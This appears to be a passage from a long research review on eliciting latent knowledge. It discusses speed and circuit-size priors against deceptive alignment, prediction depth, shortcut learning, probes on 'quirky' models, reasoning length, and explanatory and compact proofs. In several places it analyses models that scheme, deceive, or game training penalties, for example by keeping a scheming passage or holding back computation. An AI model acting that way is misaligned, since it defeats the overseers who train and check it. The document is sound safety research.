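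Hubinger turns this into a short proof. He supposes that, for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit that reaches a certain average performance works by learning, and that on one of the tasks it finds and runs a deceptive policy. He then combines the tasks into one large task, which picks one of them at random at the start and stays with it. Average performance on the large task equals average performance across the original tasks, so the same circuit is the smallest for both. The smallest circuit for this single large task is therefore deceptive on some inputs.

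A commenter on *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* pointed out that its proof works for any property, because it never uses the meaning of "deceptive" or the fact that the circuit runs a search. The main question is whether any tasks meet the proof's assumptions. Another commenter doubted that any do, arguing that if favouring speed removes deception because it is wasted work, it should also remove the search and leave only the policy that the search would have found.

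Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of any convex function, roughly one shaped like a bowl. There are far too many such functions to store an answer for each, and he would be surprised if anything were faster than a search that moves downhill step by step. The commenter accepted that storing answers wouldn't work, but still expected a set of good shortcuts to be faster than a search.

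The objection might not apply to a time penalty that also made the inner search look for fast programs. Hubinger calls this "forwarding the guarantee" and leaves it as an open problem. He says a time penalty could still be part of a solution.

### A better circuit prior for reporters

A penalty on circuit size might also work better for the reporters in the diamond vault if it accounted for how much each one depends on the predictor. A human simulator depends at most on the predictor's model of people, while a direct translator depends on everything the predictor has inferred. A proposal called the circuit distillation prior rewards this dependence.

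It starts with the number of gates in the reporter, and adds the number of bits it would take to identify the actual predictor if one knew only that the reporter answers the training questions correctly with it. Roughly,

cost = reporter's gates + predictor's gates − gates in the smallest predictor that works with the reporter.

Suppose the predictor has 1,000,000 gates, of which 100,000 model people. The direct translator has 1,500,000 gates and the human simulator has 800,000, so a penalty on size alone favours the human simulator. Under the new prior, the translator's penalty is 1,500,000, because it needs the whole predictor. The human simulator's penalty is 800,000 + 1,000,000 − 100,000 = 1,700,000, so the new prior favours the translator. If the translator had 1,800,000 gates, its penalty would still be higher than the human simulator's, because the new prior can make up only for a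 difference of 900,000 gates, the size of the predictor without its model of people.

A human simulator might game the new prior by working with only one predictor. Christiano and colleagues had already considered penalising reporters that work with many predictors, but found that a human simulator could defeat the penalty by memorising a predictor with a short description. Under the new prior, each gate the simulator checks makes the smallest working predictor one gate larger, but the check also adds at least one gate to the simulator, so it gains nothing.

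Checking only the predictor's size takes far fewer gates. This would seem to help under the rough formula, but not under the exact definition, because knowing the size still leaves about 2^1,000,000 possible predictors. A test that identified the whole predictor from a few of its gates could remove much of the translator's advantage, and nobody has ruled out such a test.

The new prior also gives less weight to lookup tables, because a reporter that stores an answer instead of reading it from the predictor depends less on the predictor. The proposal is theoretical, though, and applies to reporters that have a separate predictor to read from.

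### Whether training rewards speed

These arguments matter in practice only if training is sensitive to small differences in running time. *Distillation of "How Likely is Deceptive Alignment?"* summarises Hubinger's view that deceptive models are slower, but that pushing models to use less computation would hurt their performance too much. Part of his evidence is that the smallest network that fits its training data tends to generalise worse than larger ones. Carlsmith notes the reply that current models don't fit all of their training data anyway.

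Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so they can spend more time on a problem by writing more. The forum post *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* discusses DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model released in January 2025, and guesses that the extra time scheming takes doesn't matter for models like it. It predicts that if such a model already began its working with a short passage of scheming, training would not remove the passage, even with a mild penalty on length.

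One reason is the training method, GRPO, which generates several answers to a question and reinforces the better ones. If they all begin with the passage, training never compares them with an answer that leaves it out. The passage might also be only 50 words out of 10,000, in which case ordinary variation in the rest of the working would affect the length much more. This is only a prediction, but researchers could test it by training a model to write such a passage and then continuing with GRPO.

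Redwood Research, an AI safety group, gives a more general account in *The behavioral selection model* (December 2025). Training strengthens whatever motivations lead to the behaviour it rewards. When a schemer and a model whose goal is to do the task behave the same way, reward doesn't distinguish them. Redwood treats speed and simplicity as further influences on which motivation a model develops.

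Developers could make speed matter more. Colognese suggests attaching an output to every layer of a network and penalising late answers. A model that was already scheming, however, might hold back part of its work to get more layers. Carlsmith suggests stricter time limits and traps that take more reasoning to recognise, but warns that some such measures come close to using a less capable model.

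## Depth and thinking time in trained networks

Researchers can use trained networks to check whether quick computation goes with a simple mechanism, and whether that mechanism is the intended one. An ordinary network takes the same time on every input, so researchers instead look for the layer after which the answer stops changing, build networks that can stop early, or measure how much a model writes before it answers.

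### The layer where an answer settles

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, studied networks that classify images. Each layer turns an image into a list of numbers. At several layers, they compared an image's numbers with those of the training images and took the most common label among the 30 closest matches. An image's prediction depth is the earliest of these layers at which that label matches the network's final answer and keeps matching at every later one. If the labels at five layers are "frog", "bird", "plane", "bird" and "bird", and the network answers "bird", the prediction depth is the fourth layer rather than the second, because the label changes to "plane" at the third.

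Researchers trained several kinds of network on four collections of small images. The average depth was smallest for pictures of clothing and largest for a collection with 100 classes, as one might expect from how hard the tasks look.

To see how networks handle unfamiliar images, the researchers trained 250 networks on each collection, leaving out a random tenth of the images each time. When an unfamiliar image had a small depth, the networks agreed on it more often, were right more often, and settled on their answer earlier in training. In a further test, images with a small depth needed a larger change before the network's answer changed, and the correlation between depth and the size of that change was −0.69. This size is a common measure of how simple the learned function is near an image.

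Quick answers therefore correlated with simplicity in this sense. But the correlation doesn't show that the mechanism is simple, because a network could use a complicated mechanism to compute a function that is simple near one image.

Quick answers could also be wrong. Some images had a small depth when the network hadn't trained on them and a large depth when it had. Networks that hadn't trained on these images nearly always misclassified them, quickly and consistently. For example, birds in flight against a blue sky looked like airplanes.

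For another group of images, the later layers made the network less accurate. Among the 100 most extreme, the vote at layer 4 was right 98% of the time, while the full network was right only 25% of the time. But Baldock and colleagues picked these images partly by their depth in networks that had trained on them with the correct label, so nobody could pick out new images this way. They also warn that reducing the depth would not be enough to make a network accurate.

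An early-exit network saves time on some inputs because it can answer and stop at any of several points. Taylor, Shekhar and Taylor (2020), in *Response Time Analysis for Explainability of Visual Processing in CNNs*, timed one called MSDNet. It took longer on images with more complex features, and its times showed an effect also found in people, who recognise an object partly by how it relates to the other objects in a scene. Timing a model like this doesn't require access to its weights. But the network can stop at the same exit on two images for different reasons, so the exit alone doesn't identify the mechanism.

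### When an early answer is a warning

A shortcut is a feature that fits the training data but isn't the one people wanted the network to use. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so X-rays of patients with this condition often show a drain. A network can learn to look for the drain instead of the collapsed lung.

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond Distribution Shift* that a shortcut does harm only if it is easier for the network to learn than the intended feature. They tested this by placing two images one above the other. In training, either image was enough to determine the label. They treated the top image as the shortcut, then blanked it out to see whether the network had learned to use the bottom one. The numbers in brackets are the average prediction depths for each kind of image.

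| Top image (shortcut) | Bottom image (intended) | Accuracy with the top blanked out |
|---|---|---|
| Planes and cars (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 99% |
| Digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 51% |
| Planes and cars (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98% |
| Digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 50% |
| Planes and cars (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Japanese characters, some with a white patch (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 69% |

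Accuracy was at least 98.9% in every case when both images were visible, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. Guessing would give 50%, since there were two classes. The last row averages runs that differed widely.

In another experiment, Murali and colleagues added a white patch to pictures of handwritten Japanese characters, and the patch's position showed which of ten characters was in the picture. The average depth fell from about 5 to about 1. The network trained with patches classified only about 8% of the original pictures correctly, compared with about 98% for a network trained without them. A penalty on computation time would favour finding the patch, which is quick and simple but the wrong mechanism.

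They found the same thing in real X-rays. Their network was better at separating patients with a collapsed lung from healthy people when the patients had drains, scoring 0.94 with drains and 0.74 without, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Many answers settled suspiciously early, and heat maps showed that the early layers were responding to drains and other irrelevant details. The peaks in early-settling answers were already visible after one pass through the training data.

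The warning depends on knowing how hard the task should be. Digits have an average depth of only 2.2 without any shortcut, so an early answer is normal for them. It is suspicious for a collapsed lung because radiologists find the diagnosis difficult. If people can't judge a question themselves, as with the hacked camera, they may not know when an answer is suspiciously early.

Shortcut learning also involves both early and later layers. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, divided image networks into six blocks of layers. They trained pairs of networks that shared some of these blocks, one on clean images and the other on images with a shortcut, and compared their errors to estimate what each block contributed. No single block accounted for all the lost accuracy. Early layers mostly picked up the shortcut, while later layers mostly lost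 the features that would have worked on clean images. Retraining only the early layers might therefore leave much of the damage in place.

### Reading the truth from the middle layers

Reading an early layer helped with the quirky language models mentioned earlier. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 of them by fine-tuning eight models on each of 12 sets of questions. Alice answers correctly, but Bob follows an unreliable rule. In addition problems, his rule makes the first digit of the sum one too high, so he accepts 23 + 45 = 78 and rejects 68.

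Mallen and colleagues then trained probes, simple classifiers that use the numbers inside one layer to estimate whether an answer is true. They used only prompts that named Alice, where the truth and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to predict either one. Training likewise fails to distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, but here the bad probe would copy the model's output instead of simulating a person.

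On Bob's prompts, the probes in the middle layers usually reported the truth, while those in later layers sometimes followed the model's wrong output. The later layers still contained the truth, because a probe trained on correct labels for Bob's prompts could find it in the last layer almost as well as for Alice's. But probes trained only on Alice's prompts no longer found it reliably.

They therefore proposed choosing the earliest layer that gives nearly the best results on the training prompts. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random true example above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The rule picks the first layer whose advantage over guessing is at least 95% of the best layer's. If the best layer scores 0.90, the rule picks the first layer that scores at least 0.88. Like the penalty on downstream results, the rule favours what the model computes early.

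With this rule, the best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between the untruthful and truthful scores. In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues trained the probe on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest. It scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between the untruthful score of 0.53 and the truthful score of 0.87.

Bob can apply some of his rules without knowing the correct answer. In one set of questions, the model has to say whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob only checks whether the second contains a word like "not". The best probe still recovered 86% of the gap on these questions, so the model apparently kept a usable representation of the correct answer even when its output didn't depend on it.

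Mallen and colleagues also recorded the probes' outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions and checked how unusual the pattern across layers was on harder ones. The best versions of this test, built without any of Bob's questions, distinguished his hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95.

These results are encouraging for direct translation, but the conditions were favourable. People already knew the correct answers, and nothing in training rewarded the models for hiding them. Mallen and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights in most of the models. When they fine-tuned all the weights instead, the best probe's recovery on the harder test fell from 76% to 69%.

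Later work has tried other ways to read such answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026), for example, trains a second persona inside the model to report information the model holds, so that the persona has direct access to the model's internal state. The paper cites the quirky models as evidence that a model can represent a correct answer while giving a wrong one.

### Whether harder problems use more layers

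*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found no sign that language models use more depth for harder maths problems or for questions with more steps of reasoning. Harder problems should use more layers if the depth at which an answer settles reflects how much work the answer needs. The researchers skipped layers one at a time and measured how much the later computation changed. They found that the second half of the layers mostly adjusted the probabilities of the next word.

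In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) revisited the question using a task whose difficulty they could control. Their models read short family stories and had to name how two people were related, which took between two and ten steps. The answer was always one word, so the model had to work it out in one pass through its layers. To see how the answer developed, they took the network's last step, which turns its internal numbers into word probabilities, and applied it to the earlier layers.

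In some of the larger models, correct answers began to appear several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. The effect was clearer in models that Curth and colleagues had fine-tuned on the task, especially when they let the models lose some of their general language ability. Whether a model uses more layers for harder problems may therefore depend on how much it has been trained on that kind of problem.

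The last layers can also replace the right answer with something else. One model, Phi-4-Reasoning, had the right relation at some middle layers for up to half of the ten-step stories, but at the final layer for only about 10%. There it often predicted a blank to fill in instead, which Curth and colleagues think was partly because they hadn't used the prompt format it was trained on. A measure based on when the final output settles would count this change of format as part of the work of finding the answer.

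Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, used a similar method on models that write out their reasoning. For each token (a word or part of a word), they found the first layer whose predictions came close to those of the last layer. They counted the token as "deep-thinking" if that layer was in roughly the last 15% of layers, which means layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model.

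On difficult maths and science questions, responses with a larger share of these tokens were more often correct. The average correlation was 0.687, while the correlation between accuracy and the total number of tokens was −0.594. Each correlation came from sorting the responses into five groups and comparing the groups' averages, so it is weak evidence about any single response.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the image experiments, where early answers were more accurate. Baldock and colleagues compared depths for whole images, while Chen and colleagues compared the share of late tokens in a piece of writing. Words like "and" tended to settle early, and the results of calculations settled late, so a response may have a high share of late tokens just because it contains more calculation and less filler.

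Chen and colleagues also used the measure to choose which responses to include in a vote on the final answer. For one model on a set of competition problems, measuring only the first 50 tokens of each response was enough to choose well. A model can't have done much of the work in 50 tokens, so the measure may partly reflect how a response begins.

### How much a model writes

The number of tokens is easier to measure than depth, and it increases with difficulty over a broad range of questions. On *GIM* (2026), a set of test questions that combine several kinds of thinking, the number of tokens models use grows roughly exponentially with difficulty. *Think Fast* (2026) compares the number of tokens used by o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with models' accuracy when they answer without writing anything first. The rank correlation is about −0.7, so models generally answer less accurately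 without writing first on problems that take more tokens.

People's thinking times show a similar pattern. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares people's response times with models' token counts on questions about finding a likely explanation. After a correction for question length, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, still used more tokens on the questions that took people longer.

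But a model may write much more than it needs. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) measures how far into its reasoning a model first has the correct answer. Many problems that produce long reasoning need little or none, and models sometimes reach the right answer but end on a wrong one. The total length of the reasoning is therefore a poor measure of how much computation the problem requires.

Extra writing also helps more on some questions than on others. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) finds that length matters most for questions a model gets right only some of the time. On these, accuracy is highest near or slightly below the average length of the correct answers. Length makes little difference on easy questions or on those the model almost never solves. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) varied the size of puzzles and found that written reasoning helped most on medium-sized ones. On small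 puzzles, models without written reasoning did as well or better, and on large ones models failed with or without it.

All these comparisons lack an exact measure of how much work a problem takes. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) got one by using mazes and counting the steps that A*, a standard search algorithm, takes to solve each one. They trained a small language model from scratch on 500,000 mazes and their A* steps, so that the model would write out similar steps before giving a path.

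The model solved 80% of new mazes made by the same method, and the length of its working roughly followed the length of the A* search. On mazes made by a different method, the relationship disappeared. Palod and colleagues also gave it 100 grids with no walls, which should have been trivial. It solved five, and on some it wrote until it reached its 32,000-token limit.

They conclude that the length of the working reflects how similar a problem is to the training data rather than how hard it is. They studied one small model trained to imitate a search, so large reasoning models may behave differently. The result still shows that a correlation between length and difficulty on familiar problems can fail on unfamiliar ones, where researchers most need to know what mechanism a model is using.

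Training can also make a complicated computation quick. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) describes models that recount a set of letters every time they reason in writing, and so need more tokens for more letters. If a model needs the same operation often enough, training can build it into the weights, and the model can then do it without writing anything. In the same way, enough training on common questions might let a human simulator quickly produce the answers people would give, even though its model of people was no simpler than before.

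## Short programs, fast programs and simple reasons

We can't tell from a computation's speed whether its result has a simple reason. Program length is no better a guide, as four examples show.

SHA-512, a standard hash function, scrambles any text into a string of 512 bits. A few lines of code can list the first 2,000 primes and compute the hash of the list. This takes about 6,600 rounds of scrambling, which a computer finishes in well under a second. But the only known way to explain why the hash starts with the bit it does is to follow the whole calculation. A shorter explanation might exist, but people design hash functions so that nobody can find one.

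A program that starts with the number 1 and then, a billion times over, triples the number and adds 2 takes a long time to run, because the result has about 477 million digits. Yet we can see at once that the result is odd, because 1 is odd, and tripling an odd number and adding 2 always gives another odd number. A fact like this, which stays true through every round of a loop, is called an invariant. The same reason would still apply if the loop ran a trillion times, even though the program would take far longer to run.

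The axioms of arithmetic fit on a page, and they determine how common the primes are. Near a large number N, about one number in every ln N (the natural logarithm of N) is prime, or roughly 1 in 14 near a million. Nobody can see this just by reading the axioms. The proof that explains it is longer than the axioms, because it uses them and adds many further steps. Similarly, when programmers compete to write a program in as few characters as possible, explaining why the program works often takes more text than the program itself.

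Finally, an alarm might use a billion logic gates to analyse footage from a building, but sound only if the analysis finds an intruder and a key switch is on. The switch is off 99.9% of the time, so the alarm is almost always silent, whatever the analysis finds. This explanation is very short, but it doesn't cover the times when the switch is on.

| Fact | Program or axioms | Run | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
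| The hash starts with a certain bit | Short | Fast | Apparently long |
| The loop ends on an odd number | Short | Slow | Short |
| Primes near N make up about 1 in ln N | Short | Endless, if one checks every N | Longer than the axioms |
| The alarm is almost always silent | Long | Slow | Short, for typical inputs |

Combining length and time in one measure, such as Kt, doesn't help. The hash program is short and fast, so it has a low Kt value even though nobody knows a short reason for its result.

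### Running time as a sign of history

The physicist Charles Bennett used running time for a different purpose. As *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) explains, organised objects in nature contain evidence of a complicated causal history. Bennett wanted a measure of how much history an object must have had, and he proposed logical depth:

depth of x at level s = the fewest steps taken by any program that prints x and is at most s bits longer than the shortest such program.

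A million zeros have little depth, because a very short program prints them quickly. A million coin flips also have little depth, because the shortest program for them almost certainly contains the whole list and copies it out. A table of the planets' positions on every night for a thousand years has more depth. The shortest program for it would probably contain the laws of motion and some starting positions, and would have to calculate the positions for each night in turn.

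Bennett takes the shortest program as the most plausible account of where the object came from, and its running time as a sign of how much had to happen. A long running time therefore doesn't count against an explanation. A strong penalty on time would instead favour a lookup table, which leaves out the laws that produced the positions.

Bennett's assumption that the shortest program is the best explanation is consistent with the hash example. The short program explains where the 512 bits came from, but it doesn't give any simple reason why the first bit has the value it does. Researchers studying a reporter usually want the second kind of explanation, since they already have its program and are asking why its answers are right.

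### Why equal cost leaves the question open

In the larger Game of Life described earlier, the direct translator and the human simulator took the same time when an object had a million cells. Suppose both also give the same answers in training, and someone adds unused code to the shorter program until the lengths match. The two reporters then have the same loss, length, running time and Kt value, but they still give different answers when a thief takes the diamond and the camera keeps showing it.

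To predict this disagreement, researchers need to know why the reporters agreed in training. The direct translator was right because it read the predictor's entry for the diamond, so it should stay right as long as that entry follows the real diamond. The human simulator was right because the footage showed what had happened, so it should stay right only while the footage is accurate. The two should therefore disagree when the footage is wrong but the predictor's entry is accurate. Program length and running time don't specify when either reporter should stay right.

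This argument doesn't rule out computation time as a proxy, since the faster reporter might usually be the one with the right reason. But anyone who relies on that correlation needs evidence that it holds in unfamiliar cases as well as training ones.

### Reasons for consistency

Christiano and colleagues proposed looking directly at the reasons for a reporter's behaviour. A reporter is consistent if its answers over many inputs show the patterns people expect in the world, such as dropped objects usually falling. Both reporters can be consistent, but for different reasons.

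A successful predictor must have some internal structure that corresponds to these patterns. The direct translator's answers show the patterns because it exposes that structure. The human simulator is consistent largely because it searches for a story that fits people's expectations. The story must also fit the footage, so this works only if the footage shows the correlations people expect.

The earlier example of the neurons for the diamond's presence at minutes 10 and 11 shows what a reason for consistency might look like. Suppose the second neuron's output is a probability,

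p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = 6 × (first neuron) − 3 + (all other connections).

If the first neuron is at 1 and the other connections add nothing, z is 3 and p is about 95%. If the other connections usually add between −1 and 1, p is usually between about 88% and 98%. Someone can therefore verify that the diamond usually stays put by looking at one weight, one constant and the usual range of the other connections, without running the whole model. But that range may itself need checking, and it might not hold on unusual inputs.

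Christiano and colleagues weren't sure that a reason is best seen as a way of verifying something. They suggested it might instead be a chain of small relationships that add up to a larger one. For example, one could show that two programs compute the same function by matching each part of the first with a part of the second until the agreement was obvious. Alternatively, reasons might mainly be about which quantities are independent of each other once others are known, or they might pick out the parts of a pattern that hold on all inputs instead of just typical ones.

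They said this was probably the approach that excited them most, although they admitted it was vague. Part of its appeal is that it could be hard to cheat. A bad reporter might find a clever way to look consistent, but the explanation for its consistency would then often lie in its own reasoning about what the training process expects, rather than in the predictor.

### Three ways to use a reason

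The simplest use is to prefer shorter reasons. Training would search for a reporter and a reason together, with a loss that penalises longer reasons.

Christiano and colleagues hope this would work like a better version of the penalty on computation time. For the direct translator, consistency might follow directly from local facts about the predictor, like the weight between the two neurons. For the human simulator, the reason would first have to explain why the footage shows the right correlations, and then why inference from the footage gives consistent answers. Training would also need a way to reject bad reasons, because otherwise an empty reason would always have the lowest penalty.

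Researchers could also judge a reason by its content instead of its length. They would prefer reporters that are consistent because of facts about the predictor over those that are consistent because of facts about the reporter. This is closest to what they want, but nobody has a definition of "because" that training could use.

Finally, researchers could treat the reason as evidence. Let H be the hypothesis that the predictor and people are reasoning about the same reality, and that the reporter correctly matches the parts of their models that correspond. By Bayes' rule, finding a reason for consistency changes the odds of H like this:

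new odds = old odds × (chance of finding this reason if H is true) / (chance of finding such a reason for a random reporter).

Suppose the probability of H starts at one in a million. If the chance of finding the reason is 50% when H is true and one in 100 million for a random reporter, the ratio is 50 million. The new odds are 50 to 1, so H is about 98% likely. But suppose the reason is that the reporter searches for answers until they satisfy people's expectations. Such a reporter would look consistent whether or not it matched the two models correctly, so the ratio is close to 1 and the probability of H stays at about one in a million.

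### When the wrong reporter has a simple reason

A bad reporter arguably must have a longer reason than the direct translator if it finds the predictor's record of the diamond and then does something else with it. Its reason has to include all of the direct translator's reason plus an extra part. This doesn't apply to every bad reporter, since the human simulator uses the record only if the record helps it to model people, and often it won't.

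The human simulator's reason might even be shorter than the direct translator's. A sorting program puts a list in order because it keeps swapping items until none are out of place, and this reason is equally short for ten items or ten million. Similarly, a human simulator that searches for a story to fit people's expectations has one reason that covers every expectation. The direct translator may need a separate argument for each, such as one for diamonds staying put and another for dropped objects falling.

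Whether preferring shorter reasons selects the human simulator depends largely on how hard it is to explain the footage. If the human simulator's reason must also explain each correlation people expect in the footage, it too needs a separate argument for each expectation, and its advantage may disappear. If the search alone accounts for most of the consistency, the preference could select the human simulator.

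In the earlier experiments on shortcuts, the network was accurate on the training pictures for a very simple reason, since the position of the white patch always revealed the character. A penalty on the length of that reason would have favoured the patch, just as a penalty on time would. Researchers would have to ask for a reason that also covered pictures without patches, so they would need to know in advance which changes the reason should hold under.

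### The language a reason is written in

Even a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Suppose the direct translator's reason takes 3,000 bits in one language and the human simulator's takes 5,000. In another language with a short built-in term for "what a person would believe", the human simulator's reason might take only 2,000.

For general-purpose programming languages, this effect is limited. A program in one language can run in another if someone puts an interpreter in front of it, so the shortest programs for the same output differ in length by at most the size of an interpreter. The choice of language therefore matters little for very long programs. But if the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, the limit doesn't help compare reasons of 3,000 and 5,000 bits. No similar result can be proved for reasons until someone defines what a reason is. Christiano and colleagues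 expected a definition to emerge as researchers tried to build algorithms that use reasons.

Computation time roughly limits how long the reason for a single answer needs to be, because anyone can explain the answer by listing every step that led to it. The hash is the worst case, where that list is the best reason available. A fast reporter therefore has a fairly short reason for each answer, but a slow reporter may have one too, as the loop does.

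The limit doesn't apply to general claims, such as the claim that a reporter is consistent on all inputs. If the only reason such a claim is true is "just because", someone has to check it by running the reporter on many inputs, and may still miss the unusual ones.

A rough correlation might still be enough in practice, because the penalty only has to rank the direct translator ahead of its competitors, not measure the length of every reason accurately. Christiano and colleagues would combine the penalty with the strongest consistency checks they could find. However, training selects for reporters with a small penalty. If a few fast reporters have the wrong reason, training may select those few, so the correlation could be weaker among selected reporters than among ordinary ones.

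### What people count as simple

Psychologists who study everyday explanations have also had to decide what to count when measuring simplicity. *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (2007) counted the causes in an explanation and found that, all else being equal, people prefer fewer. But an explanation with fewer causes usually also has fewer unexplained causes, so this result doesn't show whether people care about the total number of causes or the number left unexplained.

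In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, Pacer and Lombrozo distinguished the number of causes in an explanation from the number it leaves unexplained. Suppose Billy is tired and has been losing weight. One explanation is that depression gave him insomnia and a poor appetite, which led to these symptoms. Another is that he developed insomnia and a poor appetite independently. The first explanation has three causes but leaves only the depression unexplained, while the second has two causes and leaves both unexplained.

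The experiments used invented diseases on an alien planet. In one version, a disease could cause two others, which together produced the symptoms. Of the people who saw this version, 83% chose the explanation with all three diseases over the one in which the two diseases arose independently. In another version, one disease could cause a second, which produced the symptoms. Including the first disease no longer reduced the number of unexplained causes, and only 44% included it. People who wanted fewer causes in total would have left it out in both versions. Only 36 people passed the comprehension checks, so the percentages are rough.

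People might have chosen the three diseases only because they thought the other two were unlikely to occur together by chance. To test this, Pacer and Lombrozo showed 291 people how often each combination occurred among 120 aliens. When the diseases could share a cause, people still chose the explanation with one unexplained cause more often than the frequencies justified, as if they had given it a 69% chance before seeing any aliens. Their choices followed the frequencies when the diseases formed a chain.

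A length penalty that counts everything in an explanation would favour the two independent diseases, but most people preferred a longer explanation that assumed less. Measures of how much surprise an explanation leaves, in bits, come closer to their preference.

People's preference for simplicity can also mislead them. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, give the example of an old clock that runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs would cause both problems. Alternatively, worn gears could make it run slow and a winding fault could make it skip hours. Suppose each of the three faults is present in 80% of such clocks, independently of the others. The chance that only the spring-plugs are at fault is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 3.2%. The chance that the gears and the winding are at fault but the spring-plugs are fine is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 12.8%, four times as high.

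If people ignore the faults that an explanation rules out, they compare 80% with 64% and choose the spring-plugs. In three studies with 982 participants, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo found that people tended to reason this way, but less so when the absence of a fault had visible effects of its own. Someone who judges a reporter's reasons could make the same mistake by counting what a reason includes and overlooking what must be absent for it to work.

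A preference for simplicity is sometimes justified, though. In the simulations in *Paradoxical parsimony*, simpler explanations deserved more weight as the number of hidden variables increased, and people's judgments followed the same pattern. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo also cite studies in which people preferred complex explanations, mostly in different kinds of task. Human judgment therefore doesn't provide a fixed standard of simplicity that researchers could copy into a training penalty.

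### Proofs that explain

Mathematicians often distinguish between a proof that shows why a theorem is true and one that only shows that it is. Lange (2016), in *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs*, illustrates this with a calculator keypad. Writing the three digits in any row, column or main diagonal forwards and then backwards gives a six-digit number, such as 123321 from the bottom row. There are 16 such numbers, counting both directions, and all are divisible by 37.

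One proof simply divides each of the 16 numbers by 37. Another starts from the fact that the three digits are always evenly spaced, so they can be written as a, a + d and a + 2d. The number is then

111111a + 12210d = 1221 × (91a + 10d),

and 1221 is 3 × 11 × 37. Both proofs are valid, but only the algebra shows what the 16 numbers have in common. It also applies to numbers that aren't on the keypad. The digits 1, 3 and 5 are evenly spaced, so 135531 must be divisible by 37, and it is. The digits 1, 5 and 2 aren't, and 152251 leaves a remainder of 33. Checking the original 16 cases would give no indication of what to expect from either number.

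The case-by-case proof resembles the reason "just because". It gets longer with the number of cases, so a preference for short reasons would often count against it. But some proofs cover every case at once and still fail to explain.

Lange takes an example from the mathematician Paul Zeitz. A machine picks a number p at random between 0 and 1, and someone makes a coin that lands heads with probability p. They flip it 2,000 times. Surprisingly, every number of heads from 0 to 2,000 is equally likely, with a probability of 1/2001. One proof calculates the probability of r heads in n flips as an integral:

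P(r heads) = C(n, r) × ∫₀¹ pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ dp = 1/(n + 1),

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to arrange r heads among n flips. The calculation works for every n and r, but r disappears only at the end, after a lot of cancelling. Zeitz thought that this shed no real light on the answer.

In his other proof, the same machine also decides the flips. For each flip it picks a new number between 0 and 1, and the coin lands heads if that number is less than p. The number of heads is the number of new picks below p. All n + 1 numbers, including p, come from the same machine, so p is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest and so on up to the largest. Each of the n + 1 possible numbers of heads therefore has the same probability.

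The second proof is shorter, but Lange doesn't think its length is what makes it explanatory. The result is striking because it is symmetric, with every number of heads equally likely, and the proof starts from the same kind of symmetry. More generally, he argues that an explanatory proof uses the kind of feature that stands out in the theorem. If nothing about a theorem stands out, there may be no difference between explaining it and merely proving it.

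Philosophers haven't settled on an account of this difference. *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof* reads the philosopher Mark Steiner as holding that explaining a mathematical fact means giving an explanatory proof of it. Steiner's own theory has lost support, but most later work has kept his focus on proofs. Colyvan, in *Explanatory and Non-explanatory Proofs in Mathematics*, doubts that any single account covers all the proofs that explain. Some mathematicians have denied that the distinction exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation*, philosophers also disagree about whether there is one kind of explanation in science or several.

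If Lange is right, explanatory power depends on which features of a result people find striking, so researchers can't turn it directly into a training penalty. They can measure the length of a formal proof without judging what is striking, but a short proof may not explain why the result holds.

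## Proof length as a measure of explanation

Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it is accurate without running it on every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) uses this idea to score explanations.

Running a network on every possible input and recording the results proves its exact accuracy. This takes no understanding, and the proof is extremely long. A one-line proof can always show that the accuracy is at least 0%, which is useless. Understanding the network should allow a fairly short proof that still guarantees high accuracy.

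### Length and tightness

Each proof has two parts. One is a mathematical argument that a certain program, given the weights of any network of a particular design, never returns a number above that network's true accuracy. The other is a record of running the program on the actual network, which gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy, or bound, b. Gross and colleagues then measure

tightness = b / true accuracy,

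length ≈ number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

Researchers leave the written argument out of the proof length because it is tiny compared with the network's weights. If a proof relies on structure that the weights don't have, the program returns a bound that is low but still valid. Researchers call a bound vacuous if it is too low to be informative.

The amount of computation therefore matters again, but this time it is the amount needed to check a claim about the network rather than to run the network. The two can be very different, as in the earlier example of the slow loop that always ends on an odd number.

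The method works for any kind of performance that someone can define exactly. Nobody has exactly defined what counts as a correct answer about the diamond, so a proof can't directly show that a reporter is honest. It might show that the reporter's answers are consistent, but a human simulator's answers can be consistent too.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of all possible sequences. Each had one layer with a single attention head, a component that takes a weighted average of information from the four positions.

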